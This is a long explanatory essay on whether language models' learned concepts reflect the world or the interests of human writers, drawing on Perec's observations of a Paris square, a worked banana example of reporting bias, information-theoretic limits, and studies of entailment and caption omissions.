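# Human writing as a filter on what language models learn: do their concepts reflect the world or human interests?

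## What does it mean to call human writing a filter?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text, most of it written by people. They learn about rain, money or grief only from what people have put into words. People write about only a small part of what happens, and they choose what to write about according to their interests. Some researchers conclude that a language model's concepts are taken from people and reveal little about how the world is divided independently of human interests. Others think that text reflects the world well enough, and that a model's resemblance to people is a sign that many kinds of mind would arrive at the same concepts.

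People who write about the Rue Saint-Sulpice in Paris mention its older names, a private mansion at number 27, the novelists André Gide and Mario Vargas Llosa, who both lived there, and two addresses that used to be brothels. They don't mention the pigeons, or who carried what home on a given afternoon. The street leads to the Place Saint-Sulpice, where the French novelist Georges Perec sat down in a café on 18 October 1974 to record such details. His *Tentative d'épuisement d'un lieu parisien* opens with a list of what anyone would mention: a town hall, a police station, three cafés, a church on which five named architects worked. Perec remarks that somebody has already described, photographed or counted most of these. He wanted to record the rest, "that which is generally not taken note of", in the English translation quoted in Jacket2's *A detour from more traditional paths of composition*.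 He fills page after page with bus numbers, baguettes, dogs and pigeons, but still misses most of what happens. He admits that he doesn't notice cars parking a few metres away, even though looking is his only task.

### From text to concepts

Suppose a language model had only Perec's book to learn from. The book would then be its corpus, the body of text on which developers train a model. (Real corpora run to trillions of words.) The training method is next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really does come next, and charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability:

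penalty = −log₂ p(next token | all the tokens before it)

If the text so far is "The 96 goes to" and the model gives "Montparnasse" a probability of one half, the penalty is 1 bit. If it gives one eighth, the penalty is 3 bits. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the penalty would have been smaller. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes this as repeated guessing with a reward for good guesses.

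A model can lower its penalty by keeping track of which number goes with which destination, even though nothing in the procedure refers to buses. Once it represents such a distinction internally and uses it in its predictions, it has a learned concept. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, recalled an early case in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). His colleagues had trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and inside it they found a single neuron (one unit of the network) that corresponded to the review's sentiment. The network learned this distinction without being instructed to look for it, because pleased and annoyed customers go on to write different things.

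People write reviews mainly to convey whether they are pleased with a product. A neuron that tracks this would have been useless to a network trained on a table of the same products' weights and melting points.

### Four stages between the street and the corpus

The human filter is the series of human choices that determine what gets from the world into a corpus, starting with what people perceive. Shortly after 2:20 on the first day, Perec has the impression that the square is almost empty, then notes that at least twenty people are in view. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that goals affect what people literally see, citing psychology experiments in which people miss things right in front of them that are irrelevant to their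 task. Levine thinks this tunnel vision is useful because it lets a creature spend its effort on what its goal requires.

People mention only the part of what they see that they find worth saying. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes language as a record of a small but important fraction of people's mental models of the world, the part worth sharing. Salience, or how much something stands out to people as worth noticing or mentioning, can change while the world stays the same. On the first day Perec writes down bus after bus. The next morning he reports that he has "lost all interest in them", though the buses presumably ran as before. The number of buses in his book is therefore a poor estimate of the traffic, which is an example of what researchers call reporting bias.

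The writer then has to choose words. Perec's list of colours has a blue bag, a blue taxi and a blue Citroën 2CV, and a reader cannot tell whether the three blues matched. A Russian making the same list would have had to choose each time between *goluboy*, light blue, and *siniy*, dark blue, because Russian has no everyday word that covers both. A writer can be more specific, as Perec is when he calls another 2CV apple-green, but this takes effort, and most writers usually use the first word that comes to mind. Things that writers overlook or leave unsaid are missing from the record, while things they describe in broad terms are recorded with less detail.

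Finally, only some texts survive and reach a model. Perec's notes survive because a journal printed them in 1975, while whatever the waiter wrote on his order pad that afternoon is almost certainly gone. Developers then select from what remains, and how selective they are depends on the phase of training. In pre-training, the first and largest phase, they routinely discard duplicates, spam and pages that look like poor writing. Sutskever was therefore simplifying slightly when he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that "you need all the data" for pre-training, so nobody has to think hard about what to include. But he is right that the choice becomes far more deliberate in reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the training. He said companies have whole teams who invent these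 tasks, and that they sometimes take ideas from the tests on which they want the model to do well.

The losses multiply across three stages: noticing, mentioning and keeping. If one event in ten got through each stage, one in a thousand would reach the corpus. The true rates are unknown and surely differ enormously between a royal wedding and a parked car, so the corpus is a skewed sample of the world as well as a small one.

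### The argument in premises

The case for thinking that a model's concepts are human hand-me-downs runs as follows.

1. The text in a corpus reflects what its writers noticed, cared about and had words for.
2. A model that learns by next-token prediction learns only the distinctions that help to predict that text.
3. So the model's concepts inherit the writers' interests.

"Inherit" could mean that human interests determine which of the world's many distinctions a model picks up, or that they determine where those distinctions are drawn. Perec's attention to buses explains why a model of his book would have a concept of a bus, but not why a bus moves in one piece or why the 96 keeps turning up at Montparnasse. The premises support only the first, weaker reading. The stronger one also requires showing that the boundaries of human concepts would have fallen elsewhere if people had wanted other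 things.

Those who expect minds to converge focus most of their criticism on premise 2. They can accept it as worded and still deny that it confines the model to what writers cared about, because unrecorded facts may help to predict the text. Perec notes three mopeds outside the café, and later only two, adding that he never saw the third one leave. A model that represents mopeds as objects that stay put until someone rides them away will assign the second entry a higher probability, even though Perec did not see the departure and could not describe it. Sutskever's example is a detective novel whose last page breaks off just before the culprit's name, which a reader can predict well only by working out who did it.

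The same side can also try to show that premise 1 doesn't harm its position, by arguing that writers' interests already follow the structure of the world. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* traces a related idea, that language mirrors the structure of reality, as far back as Plato, and lists it among the reasons people give for thinking that next-token prediction yields models of the world.

People who hold that concepts depend on goals accept both premises. They dispute the assumption their opponents rely on, that writers with quite different purposes would have produced text with much the same distinctions.

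### A projection of the world, or a record of minds

Three remarks did much to shape the current argument, and two of them use Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall.

The earliest is Jan Kulveit's, which he posted on Facebook on 8 December 2022, about a week after the release of ChatGPT, and published in a fuller version as *The Cave Allegory Revisited* (2023). He pictures GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, as a blind listener in a second cave, deeper than Plato's. It can't see even the shadows that Plato's prisoners see, but it hears the prisoners talking and tries to predict the next syllable. It learns a good deal about the world outside, because a model of that world helps with the prediction. It also learns about the speakers, which Kulveit thinks is in some sense easier because they are nearer. But the prisoners often talk about fictional places such as Middle-earth.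 A prisoner can compare talk of dragons with the shadows and see that no dragon ever appears there, while the listener has no such check. "Filter" is too weak a word in this respect, because writers add things that aren't in the world as well as leaving things out.

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sutskever argued that to predict text really well, a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text, and that "this text is actually a projection of the world". In his account, the better the network predicts, the higher the resolution of its picture. He said the network learns about the world and also about people, including their hopes, dreams and motivations. When he returned to the idea with Patel in 2025, he spoke of the world "as projected by people onto text", which makes people an explicit part of the process.

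In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Levine asks why models that predict video had not produced results comparable to those of models that predict text, even though they see the physical world far more directly. Levine's explanation is that language models "acquire their capabilities by observing the human mind and copying its function". On this account, they skip the hard part, which is working out from raw experience what is worth representing, because people had already done it and written down the results. Their mind-like abilities therefore need not mean that their simple learning algorithm resembles the one the mind uses.

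Video models' lag behind text models is a real puzzle, but we can't conclude much from it. Text could be a more compact projection of the world than video, in which case a text model would get ahead for a while even if both were learning about the same thing. Levine's explanation of the lag is compatible with this. He told Patel that text comes already reduced to "those bits that we as humans care about".

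"Projection of the world" and "record of human minds" are easy to confuse as descriptions of text, since any sentence is a bit of both. "A 70 goes by, full" carries information about a bus and about a man who was counting buses. A text T depends on both the state of the world W and the mind of the writer M, so a model that predicts T well will learn something about each. The two descriptions differ over whether the model's concepts mostly reflect W or M. If text is a projection of the world, as a shadow is of an object, then each writer distorts the world differently, and its shape can be recovered from enough of their texts. If text is a record of minds, adding more writers need not correct the distortions, because people who share a blind spot will repeat it. The two views therefore have different implications for whatever people have all overlooked or categorized in a peculiarly human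 way, and for what a model would learn from data that never passed through a person.

Later writers have used the cave for both purposes. Quanta Magazine used it in January 2026 to explain a hypothesis from a team at MIT that text and images are shadows of one world, and that models trained on either are coming to represent it in similar ways. Researchers at Meta and New York University, according to The Decoder, call text a lossy compression of reality and say that language models describe shadows without having seen the objects. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, says more bluntly that the models are immersed in human-produced text, "rather than the world that text draws upon". In Plato's own version, as segyges points out in *some thoughts on the platonic representation*, the shadows come from statues and images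 that people made, and the real things are further off still. Most retellings drop this detail, which makes Plato's cave closer to Levine's worry than to the MIT hypothesis that bears Plato's name.

### Natural or goal-relative?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, from AI alignment research, is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries (ones that need only a few numbers) on which many kinds of mind will converge, and that most human concepts are summaries of this kind. A bus contains a vast number of atoms, but only its position, speed, route and perhaps its load affect nearly everything that happens at a distance from it. If most systems behave this way, any mind that has to predict things from afar with limited means has reason to keep the same few numbers, whatever its goals and however it is built. On this view, a language model has a concept of a bus because buses are part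 of the world's structure. Work on "natural latents" tries to make the hypothesis mathematically exact.

A concept is goal-relative if a mind with other goals would lack it or would draw it differently. In his interview, Levine makes a good case that many concepts are. He imagines pointing a camera at a street and trying to predict everything that will happen. One could study the psychology of crowds, or the water molecules and ice particles in the clouds, and a person could spend decades on the physics without ever getting to the pedestrians. Levine thinks we need a purpose to decide what to leave out. In Perec's square, an old woman shades her eyes to read the number on an approaching bus, and he gathers from her disappointed look that she wanted the 70. The difference between a 70 and a 63 matters a great deal to her but not to the pigeons. However, the camera example shows only that goals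 affect which of the available distinctions a mind uses. A mind that spent decades on clouds might still divide pedestrians up as people do if it ever studied them.

Both views predict that a model trained on human writing will end up with human-like concepts. The model could learn them because they are natural and any good predictor would find them, or because they are goal-relative and people with those goals wrote the corpus. Since the resemblance is about equally likely either way, it gives little reason to prefer one view, and the filter may explain it without the concepts being natural. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), gives roughly this kind of explanation for the similarities between language models, attributing them to shared architecture and shared statistics of the data. Yet it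 also mentions that the early visual cortex of very different mammals develops the same edge detectors, because natural images, which no author has filtered, have the same statistical properties everywhere.

One argument that models' concepts reflect the world is that the world also shapes human interests. *Representing Beauty* (2025) argues that the physical world and a shared biology constrain how people represent things, that people project these representations into language and pictures, and that this gives models a quicker route to universal representations. The appeal to biology is a problem for the argument, because a mind built differently need not share what people owe to their common biology. But the general idea is hard to dismiss, and Perec gives an example. When he asks himself why he counts the buses, he answers that it is probably because they are "recognizable and regular",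 while the rest of the square seems random. That regularity is a property of the buses, and a mind with no interest in Paris might have picked them out for the same reason. Perec's boredom with them by the next morning, however, was a fact about him. The example leaves open how much of what people write about depends on regularities in the world and how much depends on the writer.

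## What can a next-word predictor learn through such a filter?

Separating the world's share of a text from the writer's takes a model that contains both. Let w be a state of the world, and let g be the writer's interest, meaning whatever the writer wants to achieve or convey. A corpus records neither of them, only the text t that came out. The probability of meeting t in an endless corpus is therefore a sum over every combination that could have produced it:

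P(t) = Σ_w Σ_g P(w) · P(g | w) · P(t | w, g)

The first factor is how often the world is in state w. The second lets interests depend on circumstances, as when people in a drought write about water. The third describes the human filter, and its most important part is the writing policy, the probability that a writer mentions a fact given the state of the world and what the writer wants.

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses a similar sum with one hidden variable, the speaker's beliefs. A text that begins "We swung our swords" might come from the semi-legendary Viking Ragnar Loðbrók or from a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities that each speaker would write it, weighted by how often such a speaker contributes to the corpus.

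### Predicting the world and the writer at once

Next-token prediction applies the same reasoning to one token at a time:

P(next | text so far) = Σ_w Σ_g P(w, g | text so far) · P(next | text so far, w, g)

Suppose a sentence begins "After a week in the fruit bowl, the bananas were". Predicting the rest well requires information about how bananas change in a week. It also requires using the earlier sentences to estimate whether this writer is more likely to say "brown", "perfect for baking" or "a disgrace". A predictor that ignored either the bananas or the writer would receive a higher penalty.

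A network could match these probabilities without calculating them this way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and that it would be unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. They say that a network contains a world model only if a simple function, such as a linear one, can turn its internal activity into a simplified description of whatever produced the data. Their example is the sentiment neuron in the network trained on Amazon reviews. They count the reviewers and their emotions as part of the world, and the writing and collecting of reviews as the way the network observes it, so on their analysis the neuron models a writer's state of mind.

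No table could hold every text that people might write, so a language model must learn something more compact. But it might learn only a blend of w and g, which can be misleading.

### The bananas

Suppose, using invented numbers, that bananas are yellow 90% of the time and green 10% of the time. Writers who mention a banana give its colour 2% of the time when it is yellow, because readers expect that, and 50% of the time when it is green. Out of 1,000 texts about a banana, 18 call it yellow and 50 call it green. Green makes up 74% of the colour mentions, so a reader who assumed that writers mention colours in proportion to how often they occur would conclude that most bananas are green.

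A reader who knows how often writers mention each colour can correct for this. Eighteen mentions of yellow at a rate of 2% imply 900 yellow bananas, and fifty mentions of green at a rate of 50% imply 100 green ones. The same reader can also learn from the texts that give no colour. Of these 932 texts, 882 are about yellow bananas, so an undescribed banana has about a 95% chance of being yellow, compared with 90% for bananas in general.

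Suppose a reader doesn't know the policy. In a different world, only about 26% of bananas might be yellow, and writers might mention a banana's colour 6.8% of the time, whatever the colour.

| Per 1,000 texts about a banana | Mostly yellow world | Mostly green world |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow bananas | 900 | 265 |
| Green bananas | 100 | 735 |
| Mention rate, yellow | 2% | 6.8% |
| Mention rate, green | 50% | 6.8% |
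| Texts that say "yellow" | 18 | 18 |
| Texts that say "green" | 50 | 50 |
| Texts that give no colour | 932 | 932 |

The texts are the same in both worlds, so a larger sample would not help tell the worlds apart. Any share of yellow bananas between about 2% and 95% fits these texts, given a suitable pair of mention rates. Merrill and colleagues treat a fact about meaning as recoverable from an ideal language model if it holds exactly when some relation between text probabilities holds. By that standard, the colour of bananas is not recoverable here, because every text has the same probability in both worlds.

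*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that many states of the world can produce similar text, so more data may not settle which one is real unless the learner favours some states from the start. Favouring simplicity, the obvious choice, gives the wrong answer here because a single mention rate is simpler than two.

Other texts could distinguish the two worlds. A greengrocer's delivery log with a colour box for every crate has a mention rate of 100%, so 90% of its entries would be yellow in the mostly yellow world and 26% in the mostly green one. Stories that mention bananas without giving their colour would also help. In the mostly yellow world, 95% of these bananas are yellow, so characters could usually eat them right away. In the mostly green world, nearly three quarters are green, so characters would often have to wait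 for them to ripen. Some texts are evidence of the writing policy itself, such as a complaint that the bananas are green *again*, or a paint called banana yellow.

Because each of these texts has its own writing policy, they could all be explained even if bananas were mostly green, but only by assuming a new odd habit for each kind of text, such as writing about eating a banana only when it happens to be yellow. The true account needs only the habit of not stating the obvious. A broad corpus therefore narrows down the possible explanations far more than a large pile of similar texts does. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models take advantage of this.

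*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) uses image tags and captions, which leave out much of what the pictures show. Its algorithm learned to separate what is in an image from what people think is worth mentioning. But it had the images to work from, and a model trained only on text has no such direct check on what people leave out.

### What happens when the assumed policy is wrong

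Merrill and colleagues' own theory provides a real case of a mistaken writing policy. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". The 2022 paper assumes speakers who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the cost of saying it. Such speakers have no reason to add that they have a cat after saying that they have two. The paper proves that, for them, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

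p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. Roughly, x entails y if saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* On the broad benchmarks, the test detected entailment well above chance, but only with its sign reversed, because entailed sentences were more likely continuations, not less likely as the theory predicted. The team searched books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, and found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. Speakers who avoided redundancy would produce a few such sentences in 100,000 at most, but people repeat themselves, often to explain or sum up.

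So the text did contain information about entailment, but anyone who assumed the wrong writing policy would have got the answer backwards. The team could find the right direction because they had sentence pairs that people had already labelled, which served the same purpose as the greengrocer's log in the banana example.

### A ceiling on what any model can recover

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, sets a limit that holds for every model. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. If W is the world, T the text, and Z any representation computed from the text alone, then

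I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; T)

The procedure that turns the text into Z treats the same text the same way whichever world it came from, so Z can't contain any evidence about the world that the text lacks. In the mostly yellow world, the colour of one banana is uncertain by about 0.47 bits, and a text about it carries about 0.19 of them, so no model can get more than that about the banana's colour from the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the route from situation to answer into steps that can lose information but can't add any: the input contains only part of the relevant situation, the model's representation keeps only part of the input, and the answer expresses only part of the representation.

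Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a limit of this kind on how well any system can recover what a speaker means. With M for the meaning, U for the utterance, C for the context that speaker and listener share, and H for uncertainty in bits, they write

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who is present. They assume it is small, because people usually understand each other. The second term is the ambiguity that only the context can resolve. The larger their sum, the lower the best possible accuracy from the utterance alone, even for a perfect learner with unlimited data.

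They tested this on about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, and they do so in a fifth of the lines. According to the theory, the highest possible accuracy in identifying the pronoun is about 93%. A crude rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" gets 85%. Classifiers that used the internal activity of six models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, did little better than the rule.

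The result is sound, but it covers less than the title suggests. It is about the meaning of a single line without the scene or the surrounding lines, which a corpus often includes. It also doesn't rule out learning a general pattern while remaining unsure about every single case. Nobody can tell from the text whether a particular undescribed banana was yellow, but a reader who knows the writing policy can still work out that nine in ten bananas are. What can be learned about a general pattern is limited by the information in the whole corpus, which may be far more than any one text contains.

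That ceiling can also be higher than what any one writer knew. If one villager's diary records when the wells ran low and another's records who had a fever, the two together may be evidence of a link that neither villager suspected. The inequality does not rule out a model discovering that link.

How close a real model gets to the ceiling depends partly on computing power. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that more computation can bring out what fixed data already imply, but can't create information about an outside mechanism. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the usual measures of information suit learners with unlimited computation, and proposes one for limited learners. By this measure, computation can create information, and a model trained on prediction can end up with programs more complex than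 the process that generated its data. This is consistent with the inequality, because structure that a model builds to make prediction easier need not be information about the world. It does suggest that some of a model's concepts might come from having to predict text with limited computation, rather than from the world or the writers.

### Loss, reweighting and addition

The human filter can keep a fact out of reach altogether, make it unrewarding to learn, or add facts about the people who write.

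A distinction is lost when two states of the world give every text the same probability. No model, however good, can then tell them apart from text. Such strict loss may be rarer than it sounds. Many flowers have ultraviolet patterns that guide bees to the nectar, and nobody could describe these patterns until there was a way to detect them. But people did write about which flowers bees visit, so the patterns still had a slight effect on text.

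Reweighting is a matter of degree. A distinction lowers the average penalty by the share of tokens it helps to predict, multiplied by the bits it saves on each. A distinction that saves 3 bits on one token in a million lowers the average by 0.000003 bits per token. One that saves half a bit on one token in a thousand lowers it by 0.0005, more than 160 times as much. An ideal predictor would learn both, but a model with limited size and training will tend to learn the second much sooner and may never learn the first.

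Rare facts also take more text to learn. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text their entailment test would need if it relied on counting sentences. For four-word sentences, the estimate was about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, it was ten million times as much. These figures overstate what language models need, because models generalize from similar sentences and don't have to count exact repetitions, but rarer facts still take more text to learn.

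Writers also add information about themselves, so a corpus is more than an incomplete record of the world. For example, people remark on green bananas, and any good predictor of banana texts will learn this true and useful fact about people. The sentiment neuron, which tracks reviewers' opinions of products, is another example. Such facts are errors only if someone mistakes them for facts about the bananas or the products. A mind that had studied bananas but never met a person would have no use for knowing which bananas are worth remarking on.

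These effects respond differently to scale. Scaling laws are the regular improvements that come with larger models and more data. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), they describe how closely a model approaches the best predictor of its training text and do not cover information that the text never contained. We should therefore expect larger models to learn more about writers and more of the facts that people rarely mention, but not to recover information that the text lacks entirely.

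### A model of what society knows

In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model learns a "collective world model". In their account, each person forms a private model of the world by perceiving and acting. Through conversation, people settle on a shared language that helps all of them predict their experiences, so the language comes to encode more than any one person knows. They treat the corpus as a record of this process, which a language model decodes.

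Their mathematical support is a naming game. Two agents attend to the same object, and each forms its own representation of it. The speaker proposes a name that suits its representation. The listener accepts the name if it fits the listener's own representation at least as well as the name it already uses, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that falls as the fit gets worse. Then they swap roles. The procedure is equivalent to the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The names therefore come to reflect the evidence of both agents, even though neither can observe the other's representation. The paper also cites an experiment in which the game's acceptance rule predicted how people behave.

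The step from this game to language models is weaker. The paper argues that language is the "sole informational bottleneck" between human minds and the model, and that the model's internal space therefore "necessarily mirrors" the relations among human representations. But a bottleneck limits what can get through without guaranteeing that any particular thing does. If two different sets of human representations led to the same texts, a model could not mirror both. To justify "necessarily", the paper would have to show that the texts determine the representations, and the banana example shows how that can fail.

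The account also treats each sentence in a corpus as a sample from what society has collectively inferred about a situation. If writers sampled their beliefs about the colour of bananas, they would write "yellow" nine times for each "green", but in the example they write "green" nearly three times for each "yellow". The naming game avoids this problem because the agents are already attending to the same object and only have to agree on a name. The first two stages of the filter, noticing and mentioning, are over before the game begins. The wider framework does not require joint attention, but it does not include a writing policy either. Taniguchi and colleagues concede that they don't fully address the pragmatic side of language, that direct evidence for their hypothesis is limited, and that whether real conversation carries out this kind of inference remains open.

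The hypothesis becomes more plausible but less flattering if it includes a writing policy. The model would then learn a mixture of what a society knows and what that society considers worth saying, and would have to separate the two.

### Concepts as the hidden causes of text

The second account has a theorem at its centre. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask why language models end up with concepts that people can interpret. They assume that hidden concepts c generate both the context x and the next token y:

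P(x, y) = Σ_c P(x | c) · P(y | c) · P(c)

Here c is a full list of settings, such as "French, polite, about food". The theorem says that, under certain conditions, the representation f(x) in the last layer of a perfectly trained model is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log P(c | x)] + b

The bracketed term lists the log probability of every possible combination of settings, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector. If the only concept were whether a text is in French or English, the representation would move along a straight line as the evidence for French grew. This would explain why simple linear classifiers can often detect concepts in a model's internal activity.

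This is called an identifiability result because it shows when data determine hidden variables, though here the data determine them only partly. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts, and 27 yes-or-no concepts already have more than 134 million. A model's representation has only thousands of numbers, so A must compress the list enormously, and different beliefs about c can end up with the same representation.

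One condition is that the context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about c. Liu and colleagues call the remaining doubt ε, and the approximation is good when ε is close to zero. They checked this with classifiers for 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or translation contrasts such as singular and plural or French and German. Their proxy for ε was 0.7473, even though they took it from the most clear-cut 5% of cases. The resulting error term, which they describe as small, is small largely because ε is large. The term multiplies another quantity by |log ε|, which shrinks as ε approaches one. The proxy is also a poor measure of ε because it forces the probabilities of the 27 concepts to sum to one, although a text can be both plural and French.

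Their other tests had better results. For each concept, they measured the direction in which a model's representation shifts when only that concept changes, and compared it with the direction a trained classifier uses to detect the concept. The two directions aligned in several model families, even when the team used separate examples to find each one. This is good evidence that models represent many such contrasts linearly.

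The theorem is not evidence that the concepts are specifically human. The paper describes c as "human-interpretable", but the proof never uses that description. The equations would also hold if c were a list of natural concepts that any mind would find, or a mix of facts about the world and the writer. The theorem describes how a model represents the hidden causes of text, but it doesn't provide a way to tell w from g.

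In an appendix, Liu and colleagues nevertheless claim that language models mimic the human world model and not the world itself. They cite an estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second while human behaviour puts out about ten, so what people write must be a drastic compression of what reaches them. But any limited mind has to compress, and we can't tell from the figures whether a mind with other goals would have kept the same ten bits. Liu and colleagues also give numbers such as 1, 2 and 3 as examples of tools that exist only in human minds. This is an odd choice, since counting is one of the first things one might expect a quite different mind to invent too.

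Text carries information about both people and the world, so the contrast between mimicking people and modelling the world is also too sharp. A model may even learn something about the world that nobody knew, as with the two diaries.

### Is next-token prediction neutral between goals?

Next-token prediction is neutral in the sense that the formula for its training penalty includes no goal and works just as well for birdsong or thermometer readings.

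Its average over a corpus shows where the partiality comes in. If P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's, then

average penalty = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. D(P ‖ Q) is the number of extra bits the model needs because it predicts with Q instead of P, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The world affects the loss only by affecting what people write. A model that used the true share of yellow bananas to predict colour words would have a loss of about 2.5 bits per colour word, compared with about 0.8 for a model that followed writers' habits. Training therefore pushes the model's word choice towards those habits. The model may still represent the true share somewhere, but only if this helps it to predict other texts.

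The training objective thus weights each distinction by how much it affects human text. It gives no weight to the difference between two shades of blue that no writer ever distinguishes, even indirectly, but considerable weight to the difference between "sorry" and "sorry, but", because very different text follows each. This weighting helps determine what real models learn, because their capacity is limited. It would hardly matter for an ideal predictor, which would learn every distinction that had any effect on text.

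However, a fact can affect human text without mattering to the writer, as the departure of Perec's third moped did. Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so cooks there give longer boiling times for beans. A model that represented altitude would predict their recipes better, even if none of the cooks had heard of air pressure.

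## What do people leave out when they write?

The banana example used invented mention rates, but researchers can estimate real ones for anything whose true frequency they know. Nearly everyone has eyes and a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" occur 18.5 million times, and the same phrases with "spleen" 47,000 times. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave the name "reporting bias" to this kind of gap between how things are and how often people write about them.

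They were addressing researchers who built databases of general knowledge by collecting statements from text, usually assuming that more frequent statements were more likely to be true. Their paper repeats an anecdote about Cyc, a project to encode common sense for computers. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that period in its database were famous.

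Gordon and Van Durme's best-known comparison is between murder and breathing. "Murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times in the web text and "breathed" 725,034 times, although a person breathes some 20,000 times a day and very few people ever murder anyone. Counting words is a crude method, and the order reversed when they used a program that parsed sentences from books, news, blogs and Wikipedia. It found 41,215 mentions of people breathing and 16,890 of people murdering, partly because it discarded any murder without a stated victim. Neither ratio is close to how often the two things actually happen.

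Crashes make a fairer test because official statistics exist. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, yet phrases such as "plane crash" are more than twice as common in the web text as the equivalents for motorcycles. That is about 7,300 mentions for every plane crash and fewer than three for every motorcycle crash. People also write about crashes in other years, other countries and films, so these aren't true mention rates, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of more than two thousand to one.

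### Surprise and value

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. One comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation cooperate by following a few unstated maxims. These include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), keeping to the point (relevance), and being brief, clear and unambiguous (manner). A listener learns nothing from "the man with two legs", so writers mention a man's legs when he has only one leg. Likewise, "was late" is about fifteen times as common in the web text as "was on time".

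The maxims describe tendencies, and people often break them. The entailment studies found that writers repeat themselves far more than they would if they strictly followed the maxim of quantity.

The other reason is that people prefer to write about what interests them, whether or not it is surprising. A report on a forest fire in California will give the number of houses that burned down but probably not the number of chipmunks that died. A scratch on someone's left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, but it is too trivial to report. Hair colour shows both influences. "Brown hair" is more common in the web text than "red hair" (594,997 mentions to 382,989), because people describing someone they have met often give the hair colour even when it is ordinary. But red hair is still mentioned far more often than you would expect from the number of people who have it.

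Surprise and value affect what a model can learn about the world in different ways. Surprise depends largely on how common something is, so a reader who knows that writers favour the unusual can partly correct for it. Value depends on what the writer cares about, so a wildlife biologist's report on the same fire might well count the chipmunks. This is one reason Gordon and Van Durme expect reporting bias to differ between kinds of writing.

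### The question a text answers

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used Grice's maxims to predict what people would leave out when they describe pictures. (Pragmatics is the study of how people use context to convey meaning.) They expected captions to lack four kinds of information: where things are in relation to each other, how many there are, what came before or will come after, and what is absent.

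Someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog". "Left of" would make the dog a point of reference for no obvious reason, and readers might wonder whether it meant the viewer's left or the dog's. Writing "six cats" requires counting them, and few readers need to know more than "a group of cats". If a boy is throwing a ball, the fact that it will come down is too obvious to mention, and the writer probably doesn't know what else will happen. Writers also leave out what is absent, so someone describing a cat and a dog wouldn't add that there are no parrots.

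However, someone would write exactly that if a neighbour's parrot had escaped. Linguists call the question that a text answers, whether stated or implied, the "question under discussion". It determines how much information is enough and what is relevant. In the notation of the previous section, this question is a large part of the writer's interest g. Most people who caption a picture online are answering no question more specific than "What does this picture show?", so they have little reason to count things, say where they are, or say what is absent.

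### Four gaps in two billion captions

Kamath and colleagues checked their predictions against several collections of captions. The largest was LAION-2B, roughly two billion web images with their alt text, the short description a page's author attaches to an image. They searched for a few keywords each for space, time, negation and counting, such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. Many hits were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they examined 100 of each kind by hand and scaled the counts down to match. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions contain spatial information, 1.7% a count, 0.1% a negation and 0.2% something about time. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

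The estimates are rough, and probably somewhat low because the keywords did not include "behind", "without" or "no". But even if the true rates were several times higher, they would still be small.

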